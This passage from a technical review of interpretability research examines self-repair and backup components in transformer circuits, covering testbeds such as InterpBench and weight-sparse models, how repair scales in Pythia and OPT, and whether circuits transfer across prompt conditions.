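- **Interchange loss** swaps in a circuit component's output from s and compares the result with the program's output after the same swap.
- **Strictness loss** swaps in the output of a component outside the circuit and compares the result with the right answer for b.

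One program calculates the share of "x" in a string. With "xacxa" as the base and "aaaaa" as the source, swapping the averaging step changes the program's last output from 0.4 to 0, and training requires the network's output to change to 0 too. If another component compensated for the swap and restored 0.4, the interchange loss would rise, so training discourages self-repair when a circuit component fails.

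Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until every swap in the validation data gave the required output. But those swaps use only activations that the task's own prompts produce. Zero or mean ablation may give a component an output that never occurred in training, and the losses don't constrain how the rest of the network responds to it.

The strictness loss offers less protection because a dormant backup easily satisfies it as long as the primary component is working. The interchange loss can expose such a backup when it swaps the primary component, but neither loss tests what happens when several components outside the circuit fail together.

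In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) suggest how backups could form if training swaps only one unused head at a time. Suppose a circuit head and two unused heads all do the same job. A later MLP layer could compare their outputs and ignore the one that differs. The interchange loss would penalize a simple majority vote, because the two unused heads would also outvote the circuit head when its output was swapped. More selective arrangements might survive. Anders and Garriga-Alonso were speculating and did not measure whether this happens.

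They remedy this by independently swapping each unused component with a probability of 50%. With two unused heads, training swaps both in a quarter of the steps. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for 69 models they added later, explicitly to discourage backup behaviour. The 16 main models and the IOI model were trained with only the original, weaker loss.

### Signs of redundancy in InterpBench

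Gupta and colleagues did ablate components of the 16 main models, both singly and together. In these tests, mean ablation of a single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of the answers, and usually none. Ablating all of them together often did much more damage:

| Task | Largest share of answers changed by ablating one unused component | Share of answers wrong after ablating all of them |
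|---|---|---|
| Detect spam keywords | 0% | 0% |
| Repeat each token a growing number of times | 0% | 35.9% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 36.8% |
| Share of opening minus share of closing brackets | 0% | 47.5% |
| Share of "x" | 9% | 100% |

Redundant components would produce this pattern, because each is dispensable until the others are gone. Small shifts in the output could also produce it by adding up until they change an answer. The 100% also reflects a strict standard, since an answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, the share of wrong answers fell to about 16%. Gupta and colleagues also warn that ablating so many components at once can put a network in states that never occurred in training.

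Researchers could help separate these explanations by repeating the test with larger and larger groups of components and measuring how much the output changes instead of counting wrong answers. Until someone does this, it isn't safe to assume that the main InterpBench models have no backups.

The results also depend on the type of ablation. The strictness loss requires unused components to have no effect when their outputs are swapped, but these components can still add a constant that the network relies on, and zero ablation removes it. In the bracket task, zero-ablating a typical unused component changed 75% of the answers. A self-repair study that used zero ablation on these models would have to separate the effect of losing such constants from the effect of losing the circuit's own signal.

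### The IOI model without backups

The simplified IOI circuit in InterpBench contains no backup heads. It also leaves out the negative name movers, which account for part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. In the three remaining steps, a duplicate-token head finds the repeated name, an S-inhibition head passes this information on, and a name mover raises the logits of all names except the repeated one.

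Gupta and colleagues trained a network with six layers of four heads each to follow these steps, and assigned each step to a whole layer. Training swaps each assigned layer as a unit, so it doesn't stop heads within the layer from duplicating one another. Ablating single heads could therefore reveal redundancy that the known circuit doesn't describe.

At the level of the three steps, though, the model shows little sign of redundancy. Swapping one circuit component made the answer wrong in at least 48% of cases, with a median of 99%. When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of swap for single heads of the natural IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the answer was wrong in only 2.8% of cases on average. They suggest that the natural circuit may be more spread out or redundant. The gap is large, although the comparison is uneven because a component can be a whole layer in one model and is a single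 head in the other.

ACDC performed significantly better on InterpBench than three of its four competitors, even though it finds only one of the two redundant heads in the OR gate that Chen and colleagues planted. Doing well on InterpBench is therefore little evidence that a method can find backups.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training models with very few connections. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The training data was Python code generated by versions of GPT-4, including many deliberately simple and repetitive examples. Unlike in Tracr or InterpBench, nobody specifies the circuits in advance, so these models are testbeds only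 in a looser sense.

Gao and colleagues looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. They searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss by learning which parts of a model to keep and mean-ablating the rest. The target loss was usually 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right token. Averaged over the tasks, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well. One circuit for closing strings needs only nine connections.

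They also tested the reverse by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. This severely impaired performance, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. They plot the loss but don't calculate the share of performance lost, so the result can't be compared directly with the kill scores of other circuits.

The test is good evidence against a separate backup circuit that could take over the whole task, but weaker components could still have restored part of the lost performance. As with the animacy circuits, the ablation may also have removed the backups or the early steps they needed. In the string task, an MLP layer detects the opening quotation mark and identifies its type. Without that layer, a backup for the later attention head might have nothing to copy.

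One of the circuits does contain redundancy. It tracks how deeply lists are nested to choose the right closing brackets. A head in attention layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets and writes the result to one dimension of the residual stream. Two heads in attention layer 3 write to the same dimension. One repeats essentially the same calculation, and the other copies what layer 2 wrote.

To simplify their description, Gao and colleagues removed layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's output to make up for it. They checked that this was reasonable by replacing layer 3's output in that dimension with a linear function of layer 2's. The model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set that output to zero instead.

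Ablating layer 2 instead would deprive the copying head in layer 3 of its input, which would add to the damage. The other layer 3 head repeats the calculation, so it could still work and limit the damage. Neither response is the same as a backup head increasing its contribution, and Gao and colleagues don't report how layer 3 responds to this ablation.

Their method can also hide the absence of a duplicate component from a circuit. After choosing a circuit, they fit a scale and a shift to its final logits, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. If a circuit contains only one of two parallel copies, its signal may be too weak, but rescaling the logits can correct that and let the circuit reach the target loss with half of the mechanism missing.

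Weight-sparse models also normalize the residual stream, unlike models compiled by Tracr, so they could show some self-repair even without any backups.

### Planted OR gates

Chen and colleagues built an OR gate from two deliberately redundant heads, but neither head responds when a researcher ablates the other. The remaining head writes 1 both before and after the ablation, and while both heads are active, the extra 1 has no effect on the receiving function's output. The gate can therefore be used to test for redundancy, but not for a component that responds to damage.

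Another limitation is that the input is always zero, so each head writes a constant, its bias. Mean and resample ablation would replace each head's output with that same constant, so neither would change anything. Only zero ablation can show that the heads matter. The model is useful for checking whether a search finds both heads, but it can't show how self-repair varies between prompts or types of ablation.

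### Building self-repair into a testbed

A testbed for self-repair would need both a backup and a counterweight, because a method may find one and miss the other. Both could be added to the Tracr model that computes the share of "x", since its last MLP layer is unused.

Let head A write 1.25 times the correct share to the output. One neuron in the last MLP layer acts as a counterweight and subtracts a fifth of what A writes. A second head, B, writes 0.75 times the correct share to a separate dimension that doesn't affect the output directly. Another neuron acts as the backup and adds the amount by which B exceeds A, or 0 if it doesn't:

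output = A − 0.2A + ReLU(B − A)

At the end of "xacxa", the correct share is 0.4, so A writes 0.5 and B writes 0.3. Zero ablation then gives:

| Ablated | Head A | Counterweight | Backup neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterweight | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ablating A removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the output by only 0.1, so self-repair is 0.4. The backup accounts for 0.3 of this and the counterweight for 0.1. If a method attributes all 0.4 to the backup, the designer can tell that it overstates the backup's contribution by 0.1.

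The testbed would also need a final normalization. The designer could calculate the normalization's share of the repair from its divisor before and after the ablation.

Above all, the designer must specify the right output for each damaged state as well as for the intact model. A circuit of two heads and two neurons has only 16 subsets, so a researcher could test completeness on all of them, which is impractical for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

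InterpBench's training method could produce a more realistic version. Its interchange loss currently penalizes self-repair because the programs contain none. If a program included a backup, the program's output after a swap would include the backup's response, and the same loss would train the network to reproduce it. Training would also have to swap A and B together, because swapping them one at a time doesn't train the network for the case where both fail.

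## Does self-repair grow or shrink with model size?

The most direct evidence, from the IOI task, suggests that self-repair shrinks with model size. Small models recovered all of a moderate loss, while models with several billion parameters recovered less than half, even though larger models have more attention heads that could take over when some fail.

Two earlier studies seem to support the common expectation that self-repair grows with model size. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), ablating Pythia attention heads that help interpret ambiguous words did about 30 times as much damage in a model with 14 million parameters as in one with 410 million. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) found that "student" models trained to imitate other language models lost more performance than the originals when a single component was ablated.

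Neither result shows that larger models repair more. The 410M model has 16 times as many heads as the 14M model, so if all heads contributed equally, ablating one in the larger model would do a sixteenth as much damage even if no other head responded. The students also learned differently from their teachers, so size alone may not explain the difference between them. Measuring repair requires knowing how much the ablation removed as well as how far the output fell.

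### Accounting for the loss

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta and colleagues measured both in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models suit the comparison because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers ablated "retrieval heads", which attend from the end of the sentence to the right name or link the repeated name to its first occurrence. They ranked these heads by their direct contribution to the logit difference and zero-ablated them in that order, starting with the largest contributor.

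With the final normalization's divisor held at its intact value, the logit difference is a sum:

logit difference = ablated heads + copy-suppression heads + all other heads and MLP layers + rest

Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that the model already predicts, so their term is usually negative here. The "rest" is whatever the direct contributions don't account for. After an ablation, the changes in the four terms must add up to the change in the logit difference. Each change has a name:

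- The **deficit** D is the fall in the ablated heads' contribution.
- The **released suppression** R is the rise in the copy-suppression heads' contribution.
- The **backup response** B is the rise in the contribution of all other heads and MLP layers.
- The **normalization change** N is the rise in the rest.
- The **output harm** H is the fall in the logit difference itself.

The change in the logit difference is −D + R + B + N, and the harm is the same quantity with its sign reversed:

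H = D − R − B − N

This equation is true by definition. Total repair is D − H, which is Rushing and Nanda's self-repair measure applied to the logit difference and to several heads at once. The backup response includes contributions from MLP layers and any retrieval heads still running, as well as from backup heads.

For example, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the backup response, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. Before the ablation, the copy-suppression heads had been lowering the score by 0.41 logits, so 0.32 was most of what they could release.

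### Why the damage has to be equal

With ten heads ablated, repair fell from about 80% of the deficit at 410M parameters to about 29% at 12B, but unequal damage could explain part of that fall. Ablating ten heads removes about 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another, while ending copy suppression can restore only as much as the copy-suppression heads were removing. If those heads normally lower the score by 0.4 logits, ending their suppression offsets 80% of a 0.5-logit deficit but only 11% of a 3.7-logit deficit.

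Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the models at a deficit of 0.5 logits. Since no whole number of heads removes exactly 0.5, they interpolated. For example, if three heads remove 0.4 logits and do 0.1 of harm, and four heads remove 0.6 and do 0.2, the estimated harm at 0.5 is 0.15. The intact models have similar logit differences, between 3.95 and 5.05, so the deficit is 10% to 13% of each model's logit difference.

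The results for the smallest and largest models, in logits, are approximately:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Released suppression | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Backup response and normalization | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Output harm | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The 410M model restored 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12B model restored only 0.12 of the 0.5 logits it had lost, and the remaining loss of 0.38 cuts the odds in favour of the right name by about a third.

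Most of the gap comes from released suppression. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads lower the score by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of the logit difference. In the 12B model they lower it by 0.2 logits, or 5%, so there is much less suppression to release.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves. They applied the final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which name the model favoured. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one rose above its final value and then fell back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the end. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers didn't test whether changing one would change the other. The overshoot also disappears from the averages when the right name is compared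 with the whole vocabulary instead.

### The models in between

A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The researchers had already chosen the heads and the ablation strength using other prompts. The last column is total repair divided by the deficit, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Output harm | Share restored |
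|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

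Repair drops sharply between 1.4B and 2.8B and is the same at 6.9B and 12B, so it looks more like a step than a steady decline. At 410M, the other heads restored about 80% of what remained after the release of suppression, compared with about 9% at 12B. Repair by MLP layers rose from nothing in the three smaller models to about as much as the other heads restored in the three larger ones.

The source of the repair doesn't change smoothly with model size either. In the 410M model, repair came mainly from released suppression, while the 1B and 1.4B models released almost no suppression and their repair came from other heads. Having less suppression to release can therefore explain the difference between the smallest and largest models, but not the whole pattern.

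The split between copy suppression and backup also depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. They chose two copy-suppression heads in every model based on their weights, although larger models have many more heads. If other heads in the 12B model also suppress the answer, any reduction in that suppression would be counted as backup. Total repair wouldn't be affected by the sorting.

### Backup responses still protect large models

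Some of the other heads may still matter even when their net response is small. To test this, Gupta and colleagues selected the heads that together supplied 90% of the positive response on the earlier prompts. They repeated the ablation while holding these heads' outputs at the final position to their values from the intact model. In another run, they also held the copy-suppression heads fixed. The table shows the output harm in logits.

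| Model | Backup heads held | All free to respond | Backups held | Backups and copy suppression held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Holding the backups increased the harm at every size. At 12B it added 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the other heads was only 0.07. The net figure may be smaller because some heads changed in the harmful direction and cancelled part of the helpful response, a possibility Gupta and colleagues raised but didn't test. The added harm also includes how later components react to the held heads, so the two figures needn't match.

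The 1B model shows how one kind of repair can hide another. A single head supplied nearly all of its backup response, yet holding that head fixed added only 0.10 logits of harm. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well added another 0.94. These heads had not reduced their suppression when the backup head was free to respond, probably because it restored the signal they were suppressing. With the backup head held fixed, the signal weakened and they could suppress it less. A component that appears not to take part in self-repair may therefore do so only when another repair mechanism is blocked.

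In the three largest models, holding both groups raised the harm above the deficit. The rest of the network then lost more than the ablated heads had directly contributed, so some later components must have worked less well. Holding the heads may itself have caused part of this, as in the earlier freezing tests.

It's also unclear what the backups respond to. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected backup heads. The backups' contributions barely changed or fell slightly, whereas removing the output everywhere had raised them. This is hard to reconcile with the simple account suggested by GPT-2 small, where McDougall and colleagues found that name movers turn later backups' attention away from the right name. In Pythia, the backups seem to need wider changes in the network before they respond.

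### OPT, quantization and pruning

Gupta and colleagues repeated the 0.5-logit comparison in four OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Released suppression again offset less of the deficit as size increased. At 6.7B, the copy-suppression heads suppressed the answer slightly more after the ablation. But this comparison measures only one of the three sources of repair. In separate sweeps, both the smallest and largest OPT models showed substantial total repair.

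Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, gives a more complete comparison. The researchers rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 15 levels and chose the number of heads that brought the deficit closest to 0.5 logits. They then divided the harm by the deficit:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.55 (410M) | 0.91 (12B) |
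| OPT | 0.41 (125M) | 0.98 (6.7B) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share restored therefore fell from 45% to 9% in Pythia, with some variation in between, and from 59% to 2% in OPT. The smallest Pythia model restored the whole loss under ablation but only 45% here. Repair shrinks with model size under both kinds of damage, but a repair percentage measured under one doesn't apply to the other.

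To test pruning, which removes parts of a model, the researchers zeroed half of the attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads. "Unlucky" selections included as many of the ten strongest retrieval heads as possible, while typical ones included at most five. With unlucky selections, average repair shrank as model size increased but stayed positive. With typical selections, it varied around zero with no steady trend. This is weaker evidence about size because pruning can also remove the heads that would have compensated, and the researchers didn't equalize the deficits.

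The paper's subtitle, "Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale", is a broader claim than these experiments support. Total harm depends on both how much compression takes away and how much the model restores, so a larger model could repair less and still lose less overall if compression damaged its heads less. Rounding retrieval heads never reached the 0.5-logit target in Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-2.8B, even with 170 heads rounded in the 2.8B model. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether their result explains the uneven losses that practical compression causes.

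### Do larger models have more substitutes?

Larger models seem to use more components for the same task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuits that kept at least 80% of the performance. The number of heads and MLP layers in the circuit rose with model size, with correlations of 0.72 for IOI and between 0.6 and 0.9 for three other tasks. The extra components may be duplicates, or they may divide the work into smaller parts that are all necessary.

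During training, one head sometimes took over as another lost its function. In Pythia-160M, head 5.9 was the main head for continuing sequences such as days or numbers. It lost this behaviour late in training, as head 11.0 showed more of it. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable through such changes, but they didn't measure it.

Tigges and colleagues also report that copy-suppression heads help with IOI in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name. Gupta and colleagues found that, on balance, these heads work against the correct name. The results may conflict because the studies chose heads differently. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference, which excludes any head that works against the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues chose heads based on their weights, whether or not they helped.

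A more direct test of redundancy is to remove a head and see whether another can do its job. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, call this conditional functional substitutability. They remove one head, multiply the output of another head in the same layer by the factor that best restores the model's original prediction, and calculate

substitutability = 1 − (difference from the original prediction with the substitute) / (difference without it)

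If removing a head changes the prediction by 0.010 and the best rescaling of another head reduces the change to 0.006, the score is 0.4. The best substitute head and its scaling factor can differ for every prompt.

In Qwen2.5 models, the average score of the best substitute rose with size:

| Model size | Best substitute in the layer | Better of two random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.16 |
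| 3B | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 7B | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 14B | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Larger models have more candidate substitutes, which would raise the best score even if the typical candidate were no better. The last column controls for this and also rises, so the typical candidate is better in larger models too.

Chen and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models to separate the effects of width and depth. Doubling the width and the number of heads per layer raised the best score from 0.19 to 0.25. Doubling the number of layers didn't raise it (0.24 with 9 layers, 0.22 with 18). The method only considered substitutes from the same layer, so extra layers added no candidates. It would also miss a substitute in a later layer, where many of GPT-2 small's documented backups are.

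### Available, responding and restoring

A model can have more substitutes for a head and still repair less of the damage when that head is ablated, because in the substitution test the experimenter finds the substitute and sets its strength. In an ordinary ablation, the model has to respond without that help. The substitution test also starts from the damage that remains after later layers have responded. If a model completely repairs the loss of a head, a substitute has nothing to restore, and Chen and colleagues leave such cases out of the average.

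Three quantities are easy to confuse here, and they change with size in different ways:

| Quantity | Measurement | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes available | Best substitute's score in Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 14B | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Heads that respond | Heads supplying 90% of the positive response in Pythia, 410M and 12B | 9 | 34 |
| Output restored | Share of a deficit of about 0.8 logits in Pythia, 410M and 12B | 108% | 32% |

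Suppose three heads in a small model each add 0.2 logits after an ablation, restoring 0.6 in total. Suppose also that twenty heads respond in a larger model, but twelve add 0.05 logits each and eight subtract 0.05 each. More heads respond in the larger model, but they restore only 0.2 logits. Gong and colleagues found a related gap between response and repair in GPT-2 small's backups.

### How far the trend can be trusted

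The evidence for the decline in repair comes mainly from one task with templated sentences, in model families released in 2022 and 2023. Each size is also represented by only one trained model. Gupta and colleagues' statistical intervals reflect variation between prompts, so they don't show whether a second 2.8B model, trained from a different starting point, would also restore 46%.

Other evidence doesn't establish a general trend. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads in models from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, but they didn't match the amount of damage across sizes or claim that size made a difference. The 7-billion-parameter model studied in "The Hydra Effect" restored about 70% of the loss when researchers ablated its middle attention layers, more than twice the share that Pythia-6.9B restored on IOI. The two experiments ablated different components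 and used different tasks, and such differences may matter as much as size.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for a 70B model or a current frontier model. The repair results stop at 12B and the substitution results at 14B. Researchers could extend both to larger open models, since the methods need access to weights and activations but no further training.

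## Does a circuit validated on clean prompts hold under other conditions?

Researchers usually test a circuit in the same setting where they found it. The prompts come from a few templates, the answer is a single token, and every prompt has a matched counterfactual, a second prompt that differs only in the detail that decides the answer. This clean setting lets them compare two runs position by position and score the answer with one subtraction, but it covers little of what a model encounters in use.

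A circuit validated on clean prompts could still fail when the task is worded differently, the data are more natural, or some of the model's components are ablated. Success under one of these changes doesn't guarantee success under another. For example, a circuit could work for every wording of a task and still lead to a wrong prediction of an ablation's effect.

### Different prompts for the same task

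The IOI circuit's score depends on the prompts, as Miller and colleagues (2024) found when they changed the order of the names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other studies of altered IOI prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families by sentence template, and the same name mover could keep its role across templates while carrying different internal signals. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one template works on another.

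Bayat Makou and colleagues ran that kind of test for a simpler change, keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the words were. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must supply the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. The researchers ran the search method ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

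Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns show how often a circuit gave the right answer on its own condition and on the others.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
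| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlap only slightly less than circuits from the same band, so most of the disagreement appears even when a researcher repeats the search on a new sample of the same kind of input. In Pythia-1.4B, at most 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet the resulting circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test prompts.

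The averages hide weaker transfer from common words to rare ones. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits found on the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The intact model scored at least 92.9% on every band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing much of what the common-word circuits use. Even if they are right, a researcher with only a common-word circuit would have an explanation that fails on more than a quarter of the rare-word prompts.

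In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, which was not enough to do the task. Connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. OR gates would explain this, because each search may keep a different one of the interchangeable connections, and keeping only those found in every condition then drops the step. It is therefore safer to repeat a search and keep the connections most runs find than to rely on one run or require every run to agree.

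The circuits look more alike when researchers compare components instead of connections. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer are in the part shared by every condition. But scoring a circuit by its components can be misleading. If the test keeps every outgoing connection of the listed components, the shared part's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rises from 12% to about 97%, because those include connections that the search had rejected.

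The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under the same rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

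A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, also found circuits that differed in structure but worked almost equally well across frequency bands. Neither experiment varied the phrasing, so neither contradicts the evidence that IOI circuits change with the sentence template.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, made a larger change by giving three Llama-3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the same arithmetic problems as equations, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later MLP layers by their effect on the answer.

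In the 8B model, the three lists overlapped most when they included the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer rather than more, so the highest-ranked neurons were the most likely to matter in all three formats. The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

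The result is good evidence that these neurons can determine the answer in every format. It is weaker evidence that the model calculates the answer the same way each time, because late activations from a successful run may already contain the answer. The analysis also left attention heads and earlier layers out of the circuit. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), cited by Naganna and colleagues, found that a small set of attention connections brings the numbers to the final position in direct arithmetic but is not enough for word problems and code. The steps that process a problem's text may therefore depend more on its wording than the later steps that produce the number.

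### From invented labels to ordinary words

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* uses sentences instead of random words. Each prompt lists short labelled sentences, such as a complaint about a restaurant labelled "bar" and a description of a pleasant evening labelled "foo", and ends with an unlabelled sentence whose label the model has to infer from the examples. The score is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Like a logit difference, it gives the log-odds between the two labels, in nats.

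In Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, reader heads match the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the corresponding label. The researchers identified 67 heads involved in this process, then replaced the output of every other head at the final position. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

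The table gives the remaining margin in nats. The lower rows are calculated from the reported changes.

| Heads kept | Replacement for the other heads | "zorp"/"quil" labels | "foo"/"bar" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 67 named heads | Average over natural text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Random set of the same size | Average over natural text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| None | Average over natural text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
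| 79 named heads | Output on a prompt with the same labels | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about the same size | Output on a prompt with the same labels | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | Output on a prompt with the same labels | 0.19 | −0.14 |

The 67 heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all, but mostly because of a problem with the test. The averages over natural text were so far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts that the late layers stopped working properly, so no set of heads could do well.

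When the replacements came from matching prompts, the test could distinguish between the sets. By then the researchers had checked heads one at a time and added 12, bringing the total to 79. They estimate that these 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but the table gives 59% for "zorp" and "quil" and 49% for "foo" and "bar".

The labels so far were arbitrary. The researchers next used words that describe the classes, such as "animal" and "food", and ran each prompt again with the two words exchanged. This separates two influences on the answer:

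margin with the right words = R + P

margin with the words exchanged = R − P

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35, so R is about 2.87 and P is about 2.52.

On prompts with ordinary words, the heads found with invented labels preserved only about a quarter of R. A new search found 110 more heads, bringing the set to 189, which preserved R almost completely. On prompts with invented labels, the added heads attend to the same places but barely affect the answer. The researchers suggest that many heads can copy a familiar word, while only a few can copy an arbitrary one. The first set was therefore reasonable for invented labels but lacked more than half of the heads in the final set for ordinary words. Two other models needed fewer additional heads, 52 in Llama-3.2-3B and 15 in SmolLM3-3B.

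This is only a modest step towards natural data, because the prompts are lists of short sentences in a fixed format and the model chooses between two labels.

### Heads that act as brakes

Many of the heads in this circuit lower an answer's score. In Qwen3-4B, 24 of them do this to whichever label appeared most recently, and the researchers call them brakes. Ablating all 24 raised the margin by 1.39 nats, from a baseline of about 0.68, while ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22.

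The readers favour recent examples, and the brakes offset this bias. Without the brakes, the model tends to choose whichever label came last. The model would still do better without them by average margin, but that average can hide the bias when each label comes last equally often, because the bias helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

Brakes also explain why the 189 named heads can outperform the intact model, because keeping only those heads removes other, unnamed brakes. When the labels are ordinary words, these unnamed heads also limit how much the words' meaning affects the model. Ablating the unnamed heads in the late layers raised P by about 2 nats in all three models, so a circuit without them would overstate how strongly the model follows the meaning of the labels.

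The brakes resemble the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which suppress an answer less when the name movers are removed. Ablating the brakes doesn't show whether they also suppress an answer less when the readers are removed, so their contribution to self-repair is unknown.

### Predicting what happens after damage

A faithfulness test leaves the circuit whole, so it can't show what the remaining components will do when part of the circuit is missing. Even an exact account of the intact model can't show this.

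*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* added up the direct contributions of all heads and MLP layers on each prompt, and the total matched the model's margin to within about 0.05 nats. Based on these contributions, the paper predicted that ablating the seven largest contributors in the last six layers would remove 0.3 to 0.5 nats of a 0.68-nat margin. The ablation removed 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. This result is too uncertain to establish self-repair, but it shows that a precise breakdown of the intact model's margin does not necessarily give a precise prediction of what ablation will do.

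Forecasts made by adding up the effects of separate ablations can also be too low. With "zorp" and "quil" as labels, the researchers ablated the unnamed heads of layers 22 and 23 one at a time, and the losses summed to 0.01 nats. Ablating the same heads together produced a loss of 0.36 nats. Some heads that had seemed harmful when ablated alone were no longer harmful once the others were gone.

Knowing a component's role may not be enough to predict the effect of losing it either. The researchers reasoned that the model needs many readers because each one's signal is too weak, so amplifying a few should make up for losing the rest. When they ablated 17 of 20 readers, performance fell by 0.89 nats. After they quadrupled the output of the other three, the drop was still 0.46 nats, and amplifying them further made it worse. The missing readers must have supplied information that the remaining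 three lacked.

A component may also have a second function. In SmolLM3-3B, early heads detect whether a label has appeared twice, which should help activate the readers. Ablating these heads raised the margin by 0.90 nats. The researchers think the ablation also removed other information that the heads carry.

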